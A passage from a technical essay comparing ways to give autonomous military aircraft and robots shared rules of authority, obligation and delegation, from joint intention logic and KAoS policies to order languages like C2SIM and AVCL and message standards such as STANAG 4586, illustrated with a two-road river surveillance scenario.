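where PWAG is the persistent weak goal that Smith and Cohen used to define requests and agreements, and q is the reason for the duty, such as y's order still standing. The O has to stay in the formula. If an obligation simply *were* a commitment, an aircraft that ignored its orders would have no commitment and so no obligation, and the definition would acquit every deserter. With the O in place, the aircraft ought to have the commitment whether it has it or not.

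Suppose the southern aircraft runs short of fuel and leaves its road. Under the bare operator, leaving breaks its duty but creates no further obligation. The three-place version improves on this by also requiring the aircraft to tell the commander that it is leaving. The reason q also lets the commander end the duty by withdrawing the order. He must then make the withdrawal known, because he too is a party to the goal.

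An agent can owe a duty without being under anyone's authority. If an aircraft agrees to a robot's request, it has a duty to the robot to do what it agreed to, but the robot had no right to insist. Military teams differ in that some senders can create a duty without asking for the receiver's consent.

### Permission to give an order and power to make it binding

*Authority, Deontics and Joint Intentions* (Huber, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) addresses this problem with a single framework, built on joint intention theory, for authority relationships and deontic operators such as obligation and permission. Two of its four authors, Marcus Huber and Sean Lisse, had worked on the 2004 paper. The abstract describes settings such as military hierarchies and corporations, where subordinates carry a strong form of responsibility. According to the abstract, the framework helps agents persist better when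 problems arise, keep more closely to their organisational roles, and stay within bounds when duties and prohibitions reach them from several sources. A companion paper by the same four, *Integrating authority, deontics, and communications within a joint intention framework* (2007), adds the meanings of messages. The abstracts contain neither the definitions nor any test results. They are evidence that the group combined authority, deontic operators and message meanings in one framework, but not that the framework worked better than a simpler one.

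Any such framework needs a distinction that the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, whose work the 2004 paper cited, set out in 1996. An officer has *permission* to give an order if no rule forbids him to give it. He has *power* if giving the order brings the duty into existence. Jones and Sergot analysed power through a relation they called "counts as", which holds within a particular institution. A signature counts as a sale in one legal system and as scribble in another. In a simplified notation that borrows the 2004 operator, an army *s* might have the rule

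```
SENDS c (ORDER r a)   ⇒s   (OBLIGATED r c a)
```

In army *s*, when commander *c* orders receiver *r* to do *a*, the order counts as creating a duty that *r* owes to *c*. A request creates a duty only when the receiver agrees. The rule for orders is close to what *Authority and self-knowledge* describes as the familiar philosophical view that exercising authority over people means intentionally changing the reasons that apply to them.

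Permission and power come apart in both directions:

| Case | May the sender send it? | Does it bind the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander moves his aircraft to the northern road | Yes | Yes |
| Headquarters has told the commander to leave the aircraft where it is, and he moves it anyway | No | Yes |
| The second commander, who has no power over the aircraft, asks it to cover his convoy | Yes | No |
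| An intruder transmits a forged order | No | No |

If headquarters forbids a commander to move an aircraft and he orders it to move anyway, he is accountable for disobeying, but the order is valid. If headquarters instead revokes his power to move the aircraft, it should stay where it is. A designer who treats permission and power as the same thing will build an aircraft that either refuses a valid order because its commander lacked permission to give it, or acts on a stranger's request because nobody had forbidden the stranger to ask.

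### Delegation as a speech act

A commander who can create duties still has to put a whole task into someone else's hands, with its limits. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden worked this out in detail for uncrewed aircraft that help emergency services. Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, treat delegation as a speech act like a request or a promise, following an informal analysis by Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi. A task consists of a goal and possibly a plan for reaching it. If there is no plan, the receiver has to work one out. Before agent A can delegate a task to agent B, four conditions must hold:

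1. A has the goal.
2. A believes that B can do the task.
3. A believes that it depends on B for the task.
4. B believes that it can do the task.

Afterwards, B also has the goal, has committed itself to the plan, and can actually carry it out. A intends B to do so. Both agents mutually believe all this, and that B has a social commitment to A. This is much like the interlocking commitments of a request and an agreement, but with more attention to whether B can do the job. The listed results don't include a duty to report failure, which joint intention theory would add.

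Each delegation also carries constraints, such as a deadline or a closed zone, which limit B's freedom. An aircraft that receives only a goal and few constraints has to decide far more for itself than one that receives a fixed sequence of actions and many constraints.

To make the definition usable in a program, Doherty and Heintz represent a task as a tree. The river mission might look like this in simplified form:

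```
sequence
    concurrent
        watch(north_road, 22:00, 05:00)     platform: ?
        watch(south_road, 22:00, 05:00)     platform: ?
    flyto(base)
constraint: stay out of the village zone
```

Each node has a slot for the vehicle that will carry it out and for its start and end times. The software fills the slots by holding auctions among the vehicles. An agent B counts as able to do a concurrent task under these conditions:

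```
Can(B, concurrent(a1 ... an), cons)   ⇔
      for each ak:  Can(B, ak, cons_k)
                    or B can delegate ak to some other agent
      and cons is consistent
```

Delegation is therefore recursive. B may delegate part of the task to a third agent, which may delegate part of that in turn, and each can pass the constraints on with the work. The team can do the mission if and only if all the constraints can be satisfied together. The vehicles solve this problem jointly while they are still allocating the work.

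Suppose, with invented numbers, that the commander allows each road to go unwatched for at most 30 minutes. Flying round the village takes 20 minutes, and a useful look at a road takes 10. A single aircraft that leaves the northern road to check the southern one is therefore away for 20 + 10 + 20 = 50 minutes. The constraints have no solution, so the aircraft can't accept both roads, and the delegation fails before anyone relies on it. The direct route over the village takes 5 minutes and would cut the gap to 20 minutes, but the closed zone rules it out. This early check is the most attractive part of the scheme for military use. Doherty and Heintz built a prototype on real types of uncrewed aircraft systems and worked through an emergency-service case. A related architecture, *HDRC3*, uses temporal logic to specify what should happen during a mission and to monitor whether it does. Its developers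 tested it in several complex missions.

None of the four conditions concerns authority. A ground operator can delegate to an aircraft, and the aircraft can delegate back to the operator in the same form. That suits a rescue service, where everyone wants the same outcome. In the river mission, though, the second commander meets all the conditions, just as the first does. He wants his convoy watched and has no aircraft of his own, and both he and the aircraft believe it can do the job. Doherty and Heintz expected others to add or relax conditions, and an army would have to add one about power.

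### Who stays responsible

Constraints pass down a chain of delegation, and responsibility has to be traceable back up it. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, use two operators for this. S x A means that x is responsible for achieving a state of affairs A, such as the northern road being under watch. T x α means that x is responsible for the execution of an action α, such as flying a given track. In neither case does x have to do the work in person. When x makes y responsible for an action, two results follow:

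```
S x T y α   →   T y α       y is responsible for the action
S x T y α   →   T x α       x is responsible for it as well
```

The rule that keeps x responsible comes from the old legal principle that whoever acts through another acts himself. The rule applies at each step, so if the commander makes the robot responsible for getting the aircraft to fly a track, the commander is still responsible for the flight. Tense operators extend this to future tasks, so a commander who sees to it that an aircraft will be responsible for a flight is also responsible for the flight taking place.

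Not every theory of action accepts the principle. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff assume that any combination of choices by different agents is possible. On that assumption, x can never ensure that y ensures something, because y could always have chosen otherwise, so the formula S x S y A is false whenever x and y are different agents. Their view fits an autonomous aircraft fairly well, since the commander can't guarantee what it will do. But an army usually wants to know who has to answer for the result, rather than whether the commander could guarantee it. The principle is more useful for that purpose because it keeps the commander responsible, though it doesn't settle how a court would apportion the blame.

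The two logics of delegation complement each other. A designer can use the Linköping definition to check whether a task is feasible before delegating it, and an investigator can use Norman and Reed's to identify afterwards everyone who was involved. Neither definition requires authority, and Norman and Reed count both a military command and a favour asked of a colleague as delegation.

### Rules outside the agent

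KAoS, a framework from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, puts each machine's duties in separate software, unlike the approaches described so far, which require the machine to understand them itself. *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes four kinds of policy. An authorisation permits or forbids an action in a given situation, and an obligation requires an action or waives the requirement. These correspond to the operators of deontic logic, except that a KAoS policy permitting an action can coexist with one forbidding it, which would be a contradiction in the logic. Each policy has a priority, and when both apply, the one with the higher priority takes effect.

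Their simplest example is a rule that robots must beep before they move:

1. A designer enters the terms "robot", "beep" and "move" in an ontology.
2. Someone composes the rule from menus that produce near-English sentences.
3. A directory service checks it for conflicts with existing policies and sends it to the guards, small programs on each robot's platform.
4. When the robot's software tries to move, the platform intercepts the attempt and consults the guard, which applies the obligation to beep first.

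The robot's own program doesn't have to contain the rule, so a force that buys from many makers can apply the rule even to a machine whose source code it can't get. van Diggelen and colleagues claim that new agents can join a team regardless of who wrote them or in what programming language. That is a strong argument for putting definitions of authority in one shared place rather than having every maker build a formal logic into its product. Each maker still has to let the guard intercept its machine's actions and label those actions with the shared terms. A guard can't stop an aircraft from "entering the village zone" if it receives only rudder and throttle commands.

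KAoS also handles duties that belong to a team as a whole. For example, an order may require the team to watch a crossing without specifying which machine should do it. An agent meets such an obligation if the action is done before the deadline, so it may delegate the work or carry out a different plan that counts as the required action in the circumstances. The policies also settle how a team divides up its duties. A team can have a fixed leader or let a member volunteer, direct requests to one agent or to the whole group, and have the order of steps managed centrally or by the agents doing them. These three choices yield eight kinds of team. A fixed leader can pick the best machine for each job and makes it easier to find who was at fault, but the team stops working if the leader drops out. This is a good reason to let another machine take over when machines are likely to lose their link.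 Van Diggelen and colleagues tried the alternatives in a prototype of a Mars mission. Results varied between the kinds of team, and they concluded that no one arrangement is best in general.

*APIA* (2021) instead builds the policies into the agent, which has goals and intentions and checks its own actions for compliance. Such an agent can look for a lawful plan from the start, whereas a guard that only blocks steps may let an aircraft fly to the edge of the village before stopping it, wasting fuel it needed for the detour. But the guard still works if the aircraft's planner has a fault. A careful designer would probably want both, provided that the two use the same rules.

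### The second commander's request

The second commander has now asked the surviving aircraft to watch over his convoy, while its own commander is out of reach.

In the first case, the army has given him no power over the aircraft. His message is then a request, even if he labels it an order, because no rule makes it an order. The request doesn't change the aircraft's existing duty to watch the roads for its commander. The aircraft may agree if the convoy is on a road it is already watching. Otherwise it sends a *refuse* message, and he can seek help elsewhere.

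The harder case arises if standing orders allow any officer whose troops come under fire to take over a nearby aircraft. Wood and colleagues expected units to work for one command at one moment and for another the next, and they gave the coordinating agent the job of sorting out the chain of command. The aircraft now has several things to settle:

1. **Who holds authority.** The aircraft has to establish that the sender is an officer of this army and that his troops are under fire. It can't ask its own commander, so it needs something it can check by itself, such as the control codes that some fielded message standards use to rank controllers.
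2. **Which duties exist.** The order creates (OBLIGATED aircraft second-commander watch-convoy). The older duty, (OBLIGATED aircraft commander watch-roads), is still there, because a power to create a duty isn't automatically a power to cancel someone else's.
3. **Which duty prevails.** The three-place operator doesn't rank duties. The army needs a separate rule, for instance that protecting troops under fire takes priority over observation. In KAoS this would be a matter of giving the policies different priorities.
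4. **What lapses.** The older duty could be suspended, so that the aircraft returns to the roads when the convoy is safe, or revoked, so that it waits for new orders. Standing orders have to specify which. If the commander had let the aircraft cross the village in order to watch the roads, that permission should end too, since its purpose has gone.
5. **Who must be told.** The aircraft tells the second commander that it accepts. It tells the robot straight away, because their joint plan has become impossible. And it keeps the goal of telling its own commander until the link returns.

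The 2004 repair helps most at the last step. Without it, the commander might regain contact an hour later, see an aircraft on his screen, and assume that somebody had been watching his roads.

A lost link also makes revocation unreliable. If the commander withdraws a permission while the aircraft is out of contact, the aircraft will keep using it. Giving each permission an expiry time limits how long this can continue, as it does for a joint goal. A shorter expiry makes stale permissions rarer, but it also means the aircraft will more often lack a permission that the commander would have renewed.

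### When a duty conflicts with a prohibition

This example returns to the two roads, without the convoy. Before the link dropped, the commander ordered the surviving aircraft to cover both, leaving neither unwatched for more than 30 minutes. Given the figures above, it can do this only by crossing the village, which it is not allowed to enter. Most officers would probably want it to keep out of the village, watch what it can and report the gap as soon as possible.

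Standard deontic logic doesn't lead to that answer, because it can detect the conflict but can't resolve it. Covering both roads in time entails crossing the village, so crossing becomes obligatory while it is still prohibited, and the two principles contradict each other. Dropping the principle that forbids such conflicts wouldn't resolve this one. If the aircraft must cross and must not cross, the usual rules imply that it must do both at once. Since an impossible action entails every action, the aircraft would then be obliged to do everything.

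In the 2004 approach, the outcome depends on how the aircraft's maker interprets "impossible". An agent may drop a goal that it believes to be impossible, and must then make this known. Covering both roads is physically possible but not allowed, and a maker can implement joint intention theory correctly whether or not they count that as impossible. If they do, the aircraft will give up the double watch and try to report it; otherwise, it may keep the goal and cross the village.

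The Linköping definition exposes the conflict earlier if the closed zone is among the constraints. The aircraft finds no consistent schedule and doesn't accept the task, so the commander learns of the problem while he can still change something. This works less well if the conflict appears later, for example because a new patrol closes a shorter route that the plan relied on. By then the aircraft has accepted the task and has to renegotiate with a commander it may not be able to reach.

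KAoS gives the clearest result. If the prohibition has the higher priority, the guard stops the aircraft at the edge of the zone, and a further policy can oblige it to report. This requires somebody to have set the priorities with this case in mind. The two rules concern different actions, watching roads and entering a zone, and they conflict only because of the geography and the loss of an aircraft. A check that compares policies one action at a time would therefore miss the conflict.

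An army can therefore get the behaviour most officers would want by ranking the closed zone above the watch, treating a forbidden plan as an impossible one, and adding a duty to report. It can write the ranking and the reporting duty into a shared set of policies and distribute them to every maker. The meaning of "impossible" is harder to control because it is built into each aircraft's planning software. The army may not discover that two makers define it differently until one of their aircraft crosses the village.

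## Restricted languages for military orders

Two makers can disagree about what "impossible" means only because each aircraft has to interpret its own duties. Supporters of an order language want to leave it less to interpret. They think the common language should consist of orders in a restricted vocabulary and grammar that both officers and machines can read, with no theory of what a machine believes or wants. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) say that logics of obligation often run into philosophical problems and are hard to scale and deploy. They prefer to extend the orders and rules that armed forces already use for people. Compliance with an order is also easier to check than a mental state, since radar can show whether an aircraft was over the northern road at 22:00.

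### From training simulators to C2SIM

The idea of a restricted language for military orders came from training exercises, in which officers give orders through their usual command software and someone has to re-enter them in the simulator that represents the troops. In 2001 a paper for the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) proposed a Battle Management Language for the US Army, so that a simulator could read the orders directly. Its supporters expected real troops, and later robots, to use the same language.

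In 2004 SISO set up a study group for a coalition version, with over 100 members from 11 countries. The group planned to agree on a data model first, then a grammar, and finally an ontology. In 2007 a multinational group used an early American version to connect three nations' command systems to three nations' simulators in a brigade-level scenario.

SISO issued Coalition Battle Management Language as a standard in 2014 and replaced it in 2020 with C2SIM (command and control systems to simulation systems interoperation). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence modelling and simulation standards profile* marked the older standard as superseded that October. C2SIM covers robotic and autonomous systems as well as simulators. Systems use it to exchange orders, requests, reports and the data that sets up a scenario, according to *C2SIM Server*, a page by TNO, the Dutch research organisation that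 maintains one implementation. Development has continued since 2020, and OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* lists editing tools for the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where nations test whether their systems work together.

C2SIM specifies "the 'what', not the 'how'", according to TNO's *C2SIM in nutshell*, so each builder decides how its system works internally. In a US Army test at the 2019 exercise, testers used real command devices to control a simulator through the draft standard. *Lessons Learned Implementing the C2Sim Standard* reports that they had to hardcode many of the inputs that determined how simulated units behaved, because the message format had no fields for them. The same order could therefore produce different behavior depending on the values the programmer chose.

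### The slots of an order

Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb developed a formal grammar for the language, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. It builds on the questions that military orders traditionally answer: who, what, where, when and why. A sentence that assigns a task has the following form, with optional parts in brackets:

```
OB  →  Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected) Where
       Start-When (End-When) Why (Mod) Label
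```

OB stands for a basic order. The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. The affected party might be an enemy unit that the taskee has to block. Mod is a modifier, and the label lets other sentences refer to the task. In simplified form, the northern aircraft's task in the river mission might read:

```
observe  commander  northern-aircraft  at north-road
         start at 22:00  end at 05:00
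         in-order-to enable task-12
         task-10
```

Here task 12 could be an engineer unit's crossing at dawn.

Hieb and Schade (2007) wanted orders that a machine could process automatically but that could still convey a commander's goals and concept of operations. A program can read from the purpose slot that the watch is meant to enable the crossing, so the watch has no point if the army calls the crossing off. The condition q likewise gives the reason for a joint goal. The grammar also allows a statement of intent for the whole operation, placed before the individual tasks, which can set out the purpose, the key tasks and the end state that the commander wants. A machine can read all of this, but the grammar doesn't specify how the machine should use it.

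*Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) identifies several details that people fill in without noticing. A place named in an order can be where the unit should be or where its action should take effect, so the northern aircraft could fly along the road or film it from the near bank. A trained unit can work from a task word alone, but a robot without planning software needs each step. Orders must also state prohibitions such as "do not cross phase line alpha" as explicit negative tasks, because a machine won't infer them.

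Tolk and colleagues also accepted that the language can't determine how a receiving system carries out a plan. They suggested that an order could refer to a decision matrix, a table with entries of the form "if event *j* happens during process *i*, perform process *k*". This table would replace some of the judgement that officers expect from a subordinate.

The second commander can write a grammatical order that names himself as tasker and tells the surviving aircraft to watch his convoy, but the grammar has no way to express whether he has any authority over that aircraft.

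### Trials with robots

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute for communication and information processing in Germany adapted the language for teams of robots. A user composed near-English orders in a graphical interface, and software on the robots interpreted them. In *Securing area with robots under BML control* (Remmersmann and Schade, 2012), the commander gives a high-level task, and the system breaks it down, schedules the parts and distributes them among the robots. *Smart control and detection feedback for a multi-robot border control system* (Remmersmann and Tiderko, 2013) describes a later system for guarding borders with air and ground vehicles. The system combined the vehicles' positions, detections and progress into summary reports so that a single user could control the group. In a later version by Remmersmann, Trautwein and colleagues (2016), robots could ask for permission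 to do certain tasks, as an aircraft would need to at the edge of the closed zone.

*Control Strategies for Heterogeneous, Autonomous Robot Swarms* comes closer to the problem of robots made by separate builders. Two German universities and the Fraunhofer institute studied whether ground and air vehicles could carry out a reconnaissance mission through standard interfaces, so that a user wouldn't need to know each robot's proprietary software. Another project extended C2SIM to autonomous systems and tested the extension first in isolation, then alongside several other systems in a coalition exercise.

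These projects are good evidence that orders in a military grammar can direct a mixed group of robots, but weaker evidence that separate builders will interpret the grammar the same way. In the 2012 system, for example, a planner interpreted the commander's sentence for the robots, so whoever wrote the planner decided what securing an area involved.

### Missions with three outcomes

The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, extended the idea of a decision table by putting the table in the order itself. Its Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL) came out of long experience with small uncrewed submarines. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) describes AVCL as a command language for people who supervise autonomous vehicles, with terms close to naval usage.

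An AVCL mission consists of goals such as search, patrol or rendezvous. A search goal might specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres and a required detection probability of 0.8, and leave the vehicle to plan its own track. Every goal ends in one of three ways, and the order names the next goal for each:

- **Success:** the vehicle has done what the goal required.
- **Failure:** the vehicle can't achieve the goal. An engine that doesn't start at the first attempt is not yet a failure, because the vehicle can try again.
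- **Constraint:** the vehicle stops because it is about to break a limit on its conduct. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, also use this outcome when time runs out or when the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded.

In the group's standard example, a submarine searches area A, takes a water sample there, searches area B, meets another vehicle and goes home. If the search of area A fails, the submarine skips the sample and goes straight to area B. The constraint outcome has its own branch because a submarine that breaks off a search to avoid a ship may still be able to do useful work, while one with a broken sonar may not.

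The formal version is a finite-state machine, which the group calls a Mission Execution Automaton. Its core is two functions:

```
γ : Q → Γi               each goal sends the vehicle a command
δ : (Q \ F) × Γr → Q     a goal and the vehicle's reply give the next goal

Γr = {success, failure, constraint}
```

Q is the set of the mission's goals and possible endings, F is the set of endings alone, and Γi is the set of commands. One version of the program that runs any such mission took 14 lines of code, and the submarine's mission took another 28. A person can rehearse a mission by typing the vehicle's replies, because the program receives the same three replies from a person as from a simulator or a real submarine. A mission without loops must end, and an officer with enough time can try every path through it. The group later allowed loops if each had a time limit.

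Constraints can apply to one goal or to the whole mission. A *restriction* might keep the submarine 1,000 metres from any ship it detects. A *permission* allows an action only if somebody has approved it, perhaps in advance and for a set period. *Required human intervention* makes the vehicle wait for a person to act, for example before it uses lethal force.

One of Brutzman's test scenarios shows the purpose of such constraints. An enemy makes threatening radio signals appear to come from a hospital ship. A swarm of armed robots that attacks as soon as it detects a threat fires on the ship. If the robots' orders require them to identify the target and get a person's approval before attacking, they report the signals and start searching for whoever is sending them. Brutzman was still developing these scenarios in 2020, so they are more useful as illustrations of the design than as tests of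 it.

The group chose a fixed table over automated reasoning because of its experience with an early submarine, Phoenix. Phoenix's mission program searched for a proof that all the goals could be met together under the given rules. Every mission in the water succeeded, but nobody could test the program exhaustively, and a contradiction among the rules could have made the submarine unpredictable. This is a strong argument against letting a vehicle work out its mission from general principles while under way, but a weaker one against a formal theory that designers use only as a specification, as Smith and Cohen intended. The group also accepts artificial intelligence in the individual behaviours at the level below the table. A learned search routine is acceptable as long as the table accounts for all three of its possible outcomes.

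A later submarine, Aries, ran AVCL missions in Monterey Bay with separate branches for success and failure. Those trials are the best evidence that the language works on a real vehicle. They did not include the constraint branch, which the group had not yet thought of.

### The order a person approves

The Naval Postgraduate School group holds that a commander can answer for a vehicle's conduct only if he can foresee it. It therefore requires that the vehicle run the exact order that a person approved. If the commander read one version of the mission and software translated it into another, the translation could change the meaning after he had approved it. As a test, Brutzman suggests that an officer should be able to say either that he understands the mission and approves it, or that his own team could carry it out. If he can't, the mission needs more work.

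AVCL makes this requirement somewhat harder to meet. Its designers advertise that software can convert it to and from many robots' own command languages, but a faulty converter would alter the order after approval. To prevent this, they keep the top-level table intact and require each goal to correspond to a behaviour that the vehicle's operators already trust.

That preserves the sequence of goals better than the meaning of each one. AVCL defines "patrol" as gathering information or carrying out a security mission, which doesn't specify how often the aircraft has to look at a road. The aircraft can therefore interpret an order differently from the commander even when both use exactly the same text. More detailed definitions would help, but every manufacturer would have to adopt them.

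### Checking an order before launch

An AVCL order is a structured text file, so standard software can check its syntax. It can detect a missing field or a word where a number should be, but not whether the mission makes sense. For that, the group built the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal model of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles. Its rules include the following:

- A mission starts with exactly one goal.
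- A goal has at most one successor for each of its three outcomes.
- A goal can't follow itself.
- A vehicle can perform a mission only if it has the capability for every goal and can recognise an approaching breach of every constraint.

The last rule links the order to the particular machine that will run it. According to Brutzman's list of rules, description logic (the family of logics behind the ontology) can't express this rule, so a separate query or program has to do the check.

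The group wrote the model in the Web Ontology Language, which creates two other problems. The language allows for missing facts, so if an order has no starting goal, a reasoning program may infer that it has an unstated one. The language also allows one thing to have two names, so if an order has two starting goals by mistake, the program may infer that they are the same goal unless somebody has stated that they differ. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged both problems in 2022 and were looking at a different language for the checks.

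They also claimed that the ontology can be used to prove that no run of a mission breaks a constraint. The proof assumes that the vehicle recognises every approaching breach and stops in time. The ontology doesn't model what each constraint means or what the vehicle's sensors have to detect. Separate text and diagrams cover those details.

### The river order

Suppose the northern aircraft has gone down but the link still works. The commander orders the surviving aircraft to cover both roads. In a simplified AVCL style, with the constraints in plain words, the order might be:

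```
<Mission vehicle="southern-aircraft" startsWith="watch">
  <Goal id="watch" area="north-road south-road" until="05:00">
    <Patrol nextOnSuccess="recover" nextOnFailure="recover"
            nextOnConstraint="hold"/>
  </Goal>
  <Goal id="hold" area="near-bank" until="05:00">
    <Loiter nextOnSuccess="recover" nextOnFailure="recover"
            nextOnConstraint="recover"/>
  </Goal>
  <Goal id="recover" area="base">
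    <Transit nextOnSuccess="missionComplete"
             nextOnFailure="missionAbort"
             nextOnConstraint="missionAbort"/>
  </Goal>
  <Constraint id="closed-zone" appliesTo="mission">
    Stay out of the village zone unless the commander permits entry.
  </Constraint>
  <Constraint id="max-gap" appliesTo="watch">
    Leave neither road unwatched for more than 30 minutes.
  </Constraint>
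</Mission>
```

The mission can unfold in only 15 ways, so the commander could rehearse all of them before sending it.

Now suppose that the surviving aircraft is an older type that can follow waypoints but can't compare its position with the boundary of a zone. The order assigns the mission to this aircraft, but the ontology's rules allow an aircraft to perform the mission only if it can recognise a breach of every constraint. Validation finds the contradiction and rejects the order, so the commander can look for another aircraft. This only works if somebody has recorded the aircraft's limitations correctly.

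With a newer aircraft, the order passes the ontology check even though the aircraft can't carry it out. The ontology contains no distances or speeds, so it establishes only that the aircraft can patrol and can recognise both kinds of breach. On the earlier figures, a trip round the village to check the other road takes 50 minutes, and the limit is 30. Once in the air, the aircraft detects that it is about to exceed the permitted gap, stops with a constraint outcome and circles over the near bank until 05:00. This keeps it out of the village but leaves both roads unwatched, and most officers would want it to keep watching at least one.

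A rehearsal would show the commander that a constraint outcome leads to the near bank, but not that this outcome is certain. The group also uses a simulator with physical models of its vehicles. Running it with a realistic map could reveal the problem, and so could the Linköping check on whether all the constraints have a common solution. A mistake in the coordinates of the closed zone is harder to detect. If the order places the zone over an empty field, the aircraft can satisfy every check and still fly over the village.

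### Duties between vehicles

The main objection to these orders is that they govern a vehicle's own task and cover little of its duties to other vehicles. When the robot sees the northern aircraft fall, it hasn't finished, failed or broken a constraint on any of its own goals, so its order gives it no reason to report the crash. C2SIM provides a message for such a report, but that doesn't oblige the robot to send it.

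For missions with several vehicles, Brutzman proposes giving each vehicle an order that planners have already checked against the others. Planning tools can compare orders written in the same form and detect conflicts, such as two aircraft using the same airspace at the same time. AVCL 3.0, the working version in 2020, was meant for testing missions with several participants. These checks keep vehicles out of each other's way, but they don't make one vehicle take over when another is lost.

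A better reply is to include the situation of neighbouring units in the order. Tolk and colleagues listed this among the constraints that a command language must be able to express. The southern aircraft's original order could include the condition that it keeps watching its road only while the northern aircraft reports every five minutes. If the reports stop, the watch ends with a constraint outcome and the next goal can deal with the loss.

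A goal has only one successor for all its constraints, so the aircraft would go to the same next goal whether its neighbour had gone silent or it was about to enter the closed zone. The order therefore needs an extra goal in which the aircraft tries to contact its northern neighbour. If contact fails, the aircraft covers both roads; otherwise it holds over the near bank. The extra goal increases the number of ways the mission can unfold from 15 to 39. The ontology allows the three outcomes to be divided into subtypes, which could remove the need for this goal.

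The number of cases grows quickly with team size. If each neighbour is either working or lost, two neighbours give four combinations and nine give 512. Tambe's hand-written plans for helicopter pilots had much the same problem. A general rule of teamwork eases it by covering many cases at once.

But a commander can read all 39 runs and object to any of them before launch, whereas the effects of a general rule may be hard for him to predict. I think the explicit order is reasonable for two aircraft and a robot.

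The second commander's request is harder to accommodate. Brutzman considered it feasible to hand supervision of a lifeboat-tracking mission to another vessel partway through. The river order has no provision for such a handover, so the aircraft can respond to the second commander only if someone wrote a branch for him before the link dropped.

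## Common message standards with cooperation left to the builders

Many uncrewed vehicles already follow a message standard that determines how they answer when a second control station asks for a vehicle that another station controls. Supporters of such standards want rival makers to agree on the messages and compete on everything else, including how well their machines cooperate.

### The case for one agreed layer

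Engineers usually divide a communication system into layers. A radio carries bits, a transport protocol gets them to the right computer, a message format arranges them into fields, and a program acts on the result. If everyone agrees on one layer, each company can change the layers above or below it without asking the others.

*Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon establish a standard layer for "autonomy messaging and tasking" and leave cooperation to the builders. Its model is the internet, which standardised how data travels and left room for invention above and below that layer. It also cites USB. Before USB was released in 1996, people had to open their computers and install hardware to connect a printer or scanner. Within a few years, USB was the default connection for many peripherals.

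Part of the argument is economic. Each American service is pursuing its own approach to autonomy, although a crisis over Taiwan would require the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps to work together. Separate standards also split the market, so suppliers build for smaller groups of customers and their products improve more slowly. If the whole department bought systems built to one standard, suppliers would have a good reason to adopt it.

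Yamada and Schaefer declare a commercial interest in selling autonomous capabilities to the armed forces. Yamada is a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen, and Schaefer is a vice president at Shield AI, which sells autonomy software. A company like Shield AI gains if aircraft makers have to accept other firms' software. This is a reason for caution about their view of the market, but their engineering argument can be judged on its merits.

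That argument is strong. Rival makers can agree on message fields without revealing how their planners work or accepting a common theory of teamwork. If one maker finds a better way to divide two roads between two aircraft, it can sell the improvement at once instead of waiting for a committee to revise the standard. To define a shared formal language, the committee would have to settle many more questions in advance, and it might settle some of them badly.

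The argument is stronger than its analogies to internet transport and USB. Internet transport works for everyone partly because the network can carry data regardless of what it means, whereas an aircraft given a task has to act on the meaning of "watch". USB is a closer comparison, but its designers defined classes of device as well as a plug and a way to move data, so a computer can use almost any keyboard without special software from its maker. The military equivalent would be classes of task, and somebody would have to define them. Yamada and Schaefer accept part of this, because they also call for shared definitions. Their position is therefore closer to the 2004 claim than the comparison with USB suggests, though they don't ask for formal rules about machines' obligations to each other.

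### What the main standards fix

The existing standards apply at different layers, so a force may need several of them at once.

| Standard | Main use | What it fixes | What it leaves to builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | Uncrewed aircraft of NATO members | Messages between a control station and an aircraft | How the aircraft carries out a command |
| JAUS (Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems) | Uncrewed vehicles, especially ground robots | Services, with their messages and permitted sequences | How a vehicle plans and performs its task |
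| Universal Command and Control Interface | US Air Force systems | Messages for commands and status | The software that acts on them |
| Autonomy Government Reference Architecture | US Air Force uncrewed aircraft | The boundary between autonomy software and the aircraft | Tactics and planning methods |
| Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture | US Navy uncrewed vessels | Interfaces between parts of a vessel's autonomy software | The methods inside each part |
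| MAVLink | Small drones | Compact messages between drones and ground stations | Much of the drone's behaviour |

A government reference architecture guides how suppliers design and connect their systems. Yamada and Schaefer describe one that began as a way to integrate payloads and later expanded to operations across a theatre and then to autonomy. They regard this as progress, but too slow. They also contrast the internet's approach with the Universal Command and Control Interface, which standardises messages instead of transport.

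STANAG 4586 is a detailed message standard. NATO issued its third edition in November 2012 (NATO, 2012), and a later edition followed in 2017. A draft of the third edition specifies the unit for each field, so two compliant makers can't confuse feet with metres. Angles are in radians, positions use a single model of the Earth, and times are in milliseconds from the start of 2000.

The standard also accommodates differences between aircraft through a vehicle-specific module, software that translates between the common messages and an aircraft's own commands. The module can run in the aircraft or on the ground, so a force can add an old aircraft with little change to its design. For anything too unusual for the common messages, the module can send the control station a display to show its operator. If an engine develops a fault, for example, the station shows a standard warning light. When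 the operator clicks on it, the module supplies a page about that particular engine, which the station can show without needing to interpret its contents.

This works well for an operator who can read the page, but another machine that receives the same page can't use it to decide whether the aircraft is still fit to watch a road.

The draft leaves behaviour just as open. It defines a set of operating modes, but "the specific implementation is left up to the vehicle manufacturer." It also lists the strategy for a lost link among the functions that vary from one aircraft to another. In the river mission, two aircraft could both comply, yet one might fly home when the radio link drops while the other keeps watching. NATO acknowledged that compliance makes full interoperability possible but doesn't achieve it, and that the standard doesn't prescribe how nations should operate their aircraft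 together.

### Goals and closed zones in a message standard

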